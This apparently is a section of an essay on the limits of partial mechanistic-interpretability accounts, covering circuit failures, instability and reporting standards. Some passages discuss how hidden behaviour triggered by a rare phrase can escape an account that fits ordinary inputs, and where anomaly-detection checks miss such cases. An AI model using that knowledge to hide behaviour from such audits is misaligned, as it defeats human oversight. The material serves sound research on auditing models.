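The hardest claim for a partial account to support is that the rest of the network doesn't matter. Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on altered prompts that no longer showed which name was right, then restored selected attention heads to their values from the original prompts. Restoring three heads recovered 96.4% of the model's preference for the right name on average, and restoring 13 recovered 97.2%. Each result is strong evidence that those heads can carry the answer. But because three heads recovered almost as much as 13, the second result doesn't show that all 13 are necessary,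 and neither result shows that the rest of the model is irrelevant.

Researchers often use stronger words than their methods support. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 47% to 54% could suggest more than the evidence showed, depending on how they treated conventional phrases such as "the circuit". For example, some papers reported that a model "encodes" a property when a probe had only decoded it. Language models did most of the classification, and seven of them agreed only moderately on how large the gaps were. Joshi and colleagues stress that their result is about wording and doesn't show that the findings are unreliable.

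### When an account fails on 1% of inputs

A failure rate of 1% can be harmless or disastrous, depending on which inputs fail and who chooses them. For example, a hypothetical network approves payments. According to the account, it compares the signature on each request with the one on file and rejects the request if they differ. The table shows three ways this account could be wrong 1% of the time.

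| Situation | Forged requests | Forgeries approved |
|---|---|---|
| The network approves 1% of forgeries, and forgeries arrive at random | 10,000 | 100 |
| The network approves 1% of forgeries, and a forger looks for one that works | 10,000 | about 9,900 |
| The network approves everything, and 1% of all 10,000 requests are forged | 100 | 100 |

When forgeries arrive at random, the failure rate predicts the harm well. If each approved forgery costs $500, the bank can expect to lose $50,000 and could insure itself against the loss.

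A forger who can see the outcome and reuse a successful request needs about 100 attempts to find one, and almost every attempt after that succeeds. The account is as accurate as before, but the loss is about 99 times as large because the forger has changed which inputs the network receives.

In the last situation, the account is right about all 9,900 genuine requests and wrong about every forgery. It scores 99% even though the network never compares signatures. That average is useless to the bank, which wanted the account in order to rule out exactly the cases where the account fails.

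The remedy is to test forgeries separately, because a random sample of 300 requests would contain only about three. A test on 300 forgeries would expose the problem immediately. The same applies to a claim that a model has no hidden harmful behaviour. If the behaviour appears only after a rare phrase, an account that omits it can match the model on nearly every ordinary input.

Searching for failures automatically is harder when nobody knows what they look like. Asiaee compared random swaps with a method that concentrated on neurons involved in earlier failures, measuring how many swaps each needed to establish that a compressed digit network agreed with the original less than 70% of the time. The targeted method needed a median of 118 swaps and random sampling needed 88, although random sampling was slower in three of the five matched runs. About 45% of all swaps failed in this experiment,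 so it provides little evidence about finding failures that occur once in a hundred swaps or less.

### Accounts applied beyond their original data

Tests on new data have exposed limits that the original tests missed. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the attention layer that finds the matching bracket, keeping only a few directions of the vectors it compares. With four directions, the simplified network almost always matched the original's predictions on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's.

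The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. This was enough for the familiar arrangements but not for all the new ones. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated what the original could do.

Another simplification, which put all the attention on the highest-scoring token instead of spreading it over several, led to the opposite mistake. It matched the original model well on new arrangements of brackets, but on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time.

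Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in transformers trained on Java code. After they simplified one attention head, the network agreed with the original on 75% of characters in repeated names in Java, but on as few as 61% in programming languages it had not trained on. They found no noticeable gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so an account can stay accurate under one kind of change and fail under another. They compare this to research on the retina, where scientists long used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Some cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which experiments with those stimuli could not have revealed.

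### Three extra words

The best-known circuit in a language model is a clearer case, because researchers had stated its algorithm in words. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, GPT-2 small has to answer "Mary". According to the original account, the circuit finds all the names, removes any that appear twice and outputs the one that remains.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added "Mary was happy" to the prompt before John gives away the drink. Both names now appear twice, so the algorithm has no name left to output. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" with about 89% confidence. In another version, Mary's name appeared three times. The table shows how strongly the model and the isolated circuit preferred the right name, measured as the difference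 between the two names' scores.

| Mentions of Mary before the answer | Full model | Isolated circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test a circuit, by replacing everything outside it with average values. The original circuit lets the heads that detect repeated names receive information from John's second mention, but not from Mary's. In isolation, those heads could therefore detect only John's repetition, which always pointed the circuit to Mary. The full model also detects Mary's repetition, which makes its prediction less certain.

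When the researchers searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found the same 26 components and all 110 of the original connections, plus 10 new connections when the prompt mentioned Mary twice and 20 when it mentioned her three times. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is true of its components but not of the stated algorithm. The original experiments supported the claim that these heads help to choose the name, but not the claim that GPT-2 solves the task by removing repeated names.

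### How much a circuit depends on the analysis

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) examines whether researchers would find the same account again if they repeated the analysis. It searches for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

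| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Inputs on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same examples | 0.56 | 44% |
| New examples of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.56 means they share about 72% of their connections. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers paraphrased prompts for only two of the three tasks.

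Changing the search settings had a larger effect. When the instruction-tuned Llama model had to name a year later than a given one, two versions of the same method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections, with only three in common. Each circuit disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the inputs, so neither was preferable by this measure.

The resulting explanations can contradict each other. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports 7,561 analyses of one model on one task, each using a defensible combination of choices. About 48% traced the behaviour to early layers and 44% to late ones. If two of these analyses are chosen at random, there is a 42% chance that one points to early layers and the other to late ones. A researcher who ran only one analysis would not have seen this disagreement.

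Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation, so an unstable search doesn't prove that the network itself works in an unstable way. They also found that a common test can make circuits look much better than they are. If researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component, instead of only the ones they selected, accuracy can rise by up to 85 percentage points. The result is then mostly evidence about connections that the account doesn't mention.

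Stability may help filter circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping a few examples for equivalent ones can substantially change a circuit, and reports that circuits certified as stable generalise better to unfamiliar data. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) links stability to how well the model itself generalises.

### The defence from idealisation

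A defender of partial accounts can reply that science is full of useful models that are not exactly true. The ideal gas law is a standard example:

$$PV = nRT$$

The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of an amount *n* of gas, where *R* is a constant. The law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, which is false of every real gas. Engineers use it anyway, and a description of every molecule would be less useful to them. On this view, an algorithm that captures the main steps of a network can explain it well even if swapping activations between inputs sometimes produces outputs the algorithm doesn't predict.

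This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only an exact account can explain anything. But the gas law has known limits. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, it is off by about 0.5% at atmospheric pressure and by about 5% at ten times that pressure. Physicists also know that the error arises because molecules take up space and attract each other, and that both effects matter more when the molecules are close together. An engineer can therefore tell in advance when to use a better equation.

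Nothing in the account of GPT-2's name circuit indicated that three extra words would put an input outside the range it covers. Researchers discovered this only by trying them. An IIA of 70% indicates even less about where an account applies.

The defender could point out that people used gas laws long before they could explain the laws' limits. Robert Boyle published his law relating the pressure and volume of a gas in 1662, and Johannes van der Waals derived his correction for the size and attraction of molecules only in 1873. In the meantime, knowing a range of pressures in which Boyle's law had worked was enough for many purposes. An account of a network can likewise be useful without a theory of its errors, if researchers have measured where it holds.

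That range is harder to state for a network. Pressure and temperature are only two numbers, and small changes in them usually cause small changes in the error. Prompts can differ in many more ways, and a small change in wording can activate another mechanism. People may also search for inputs on which an account of a network fails, as the forger does.

Some accounts of neural networks do include their own limits. OpenAI's researchers used their account of a bracket-closing circuit to predict that the circuit would fail on long lists, and ARC calculated the error rate of its two-neuron network from the weights. These accounts are idealisations in the same sense as the gas law, because they explain their own exceptions. Both concern networks much simpler than current language models.

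Joshi and colleagues raise a similar problem for pragmatic interpretability. They argue that success on a chosen task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail elsewhere. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which fail when the data change. Someone may need only a tool that works, but they still need a reason to expect it to work on new inputs.

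### Flagging inputs outside the account

If researchers can recognise the inputs an account doesn't cover, they can use the account for the rest. Erik Jenner describes one version of this, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in a forum post that compares ways of testing explanations. Researchers fit an explanation to a reference set of normal inputs, then flag any new input for which the explanation doesn't hold.

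In the payment example, the check could work as follows:

1. Run the network on the new request.
2. Copy in the value "signatures differ" from a reference request that the network rejected.
3. See whether the network now rejects the new request, as the account predicts.
4. Repeat this with other reference requests, and send the new one to a person if too many swaps fail.

If a forged request gets approved through some other route, such as a secret code in the address line, the swap won't stop the approval and the system will flag the request. But if the network mistakes a good forgery for a real signature, copying in "signatures differ" will lead to a rejection, as predicted, and the check will find nothing wrong. Swaps of this kind can detect a change in how the network uses a variable, but they can't show that the variable has the wrong value unless someone knows the right one.

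Jenner also warns against making the explanation too strict. An explanation that has to cover every mechanism in the network will include the abnormal one, so it will hold on the inputs it should have flagged. The post proposes the idea but does not test it.

The closest results come from Li and colleagues' classifiers, which picked out new prompts with an IIA of 98%. But those prompts were similar to the training prompts, and a warning would be most useful on unusual inputs.

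Even an imperfect detector of an account's failures could reduce errors considerably. Suppose an account fails on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the other inputs. People would have to review 585 inputs. Among the remaining 9,415, the account would fail on 10, or about 0.1% instead of 1%. However, the low error rate offers little protection if someone deliberately searches for those 10.

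### How laboratories describe their coverage

In its 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which included the two pathways for addition, Anthropic acknowledged that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and that even the successful examples captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Anthropic's researchers reported "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they chose. That doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of what Claude does, because the figure may not apply to the requests that users send. "Satisfying insight" is the researchers' own judgement, and it is a lower standard than requiring the model to match an algorithm under intervention.

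Other laboratories describe coverage in different units, so nobody can combine or rank their reports. OpenAI's researchers report on a selection of tasks, and ARC reports on a list of networks that includes the one it hasn't fully explained. These reports are still more useful than a list of successes that omits the failures.

### What to report about a partial match

Like a claim of full faithfulness, a report of a partial match needs to specify the inputs, the interventions, the meaning of "same output" and the tolerance. It should also cover the following points.

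- Where the account fails. A rule that identifies these inputs in advance is much more useful than an average score.
- How it does on the cases that matter most. If the account is supposed to rule out a behaviour, its score on attempts to trigger that behaviour should appear separately.
- Which data the researchers used to find the account and which they used to test it, including how the two sets differ.
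- How much the account changes when they repeat the analysis. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of at least 0.8 across 100 or more resampled datasets before anyone calls a circuit stable.
- How many candidates they tried. Asiaee recommends correcting for this or stating clearly that the uncertainty ranges are too optimistic, because the best of many scores is partly luck.

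Two proposals would make such reports easier to check. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audits ten papers and argues that researchers should state the assumptions on which their causal conclusions depend. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit provides evidence for each item on a checklist. The tool can find missing evidence, but someone still has to judge the quality of the evidence provided.

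A suitable statement about the name circuit could be short: "On prompts where only the giver's name is repeated, this circuit reproduces 90% of GPT-2 small's average preference for the right name. Its average preference is 29% larger than the model's when the receiver's name appears twice before the answer, and 159% larger when it appears three times. We have not tested prompts with more than two people."
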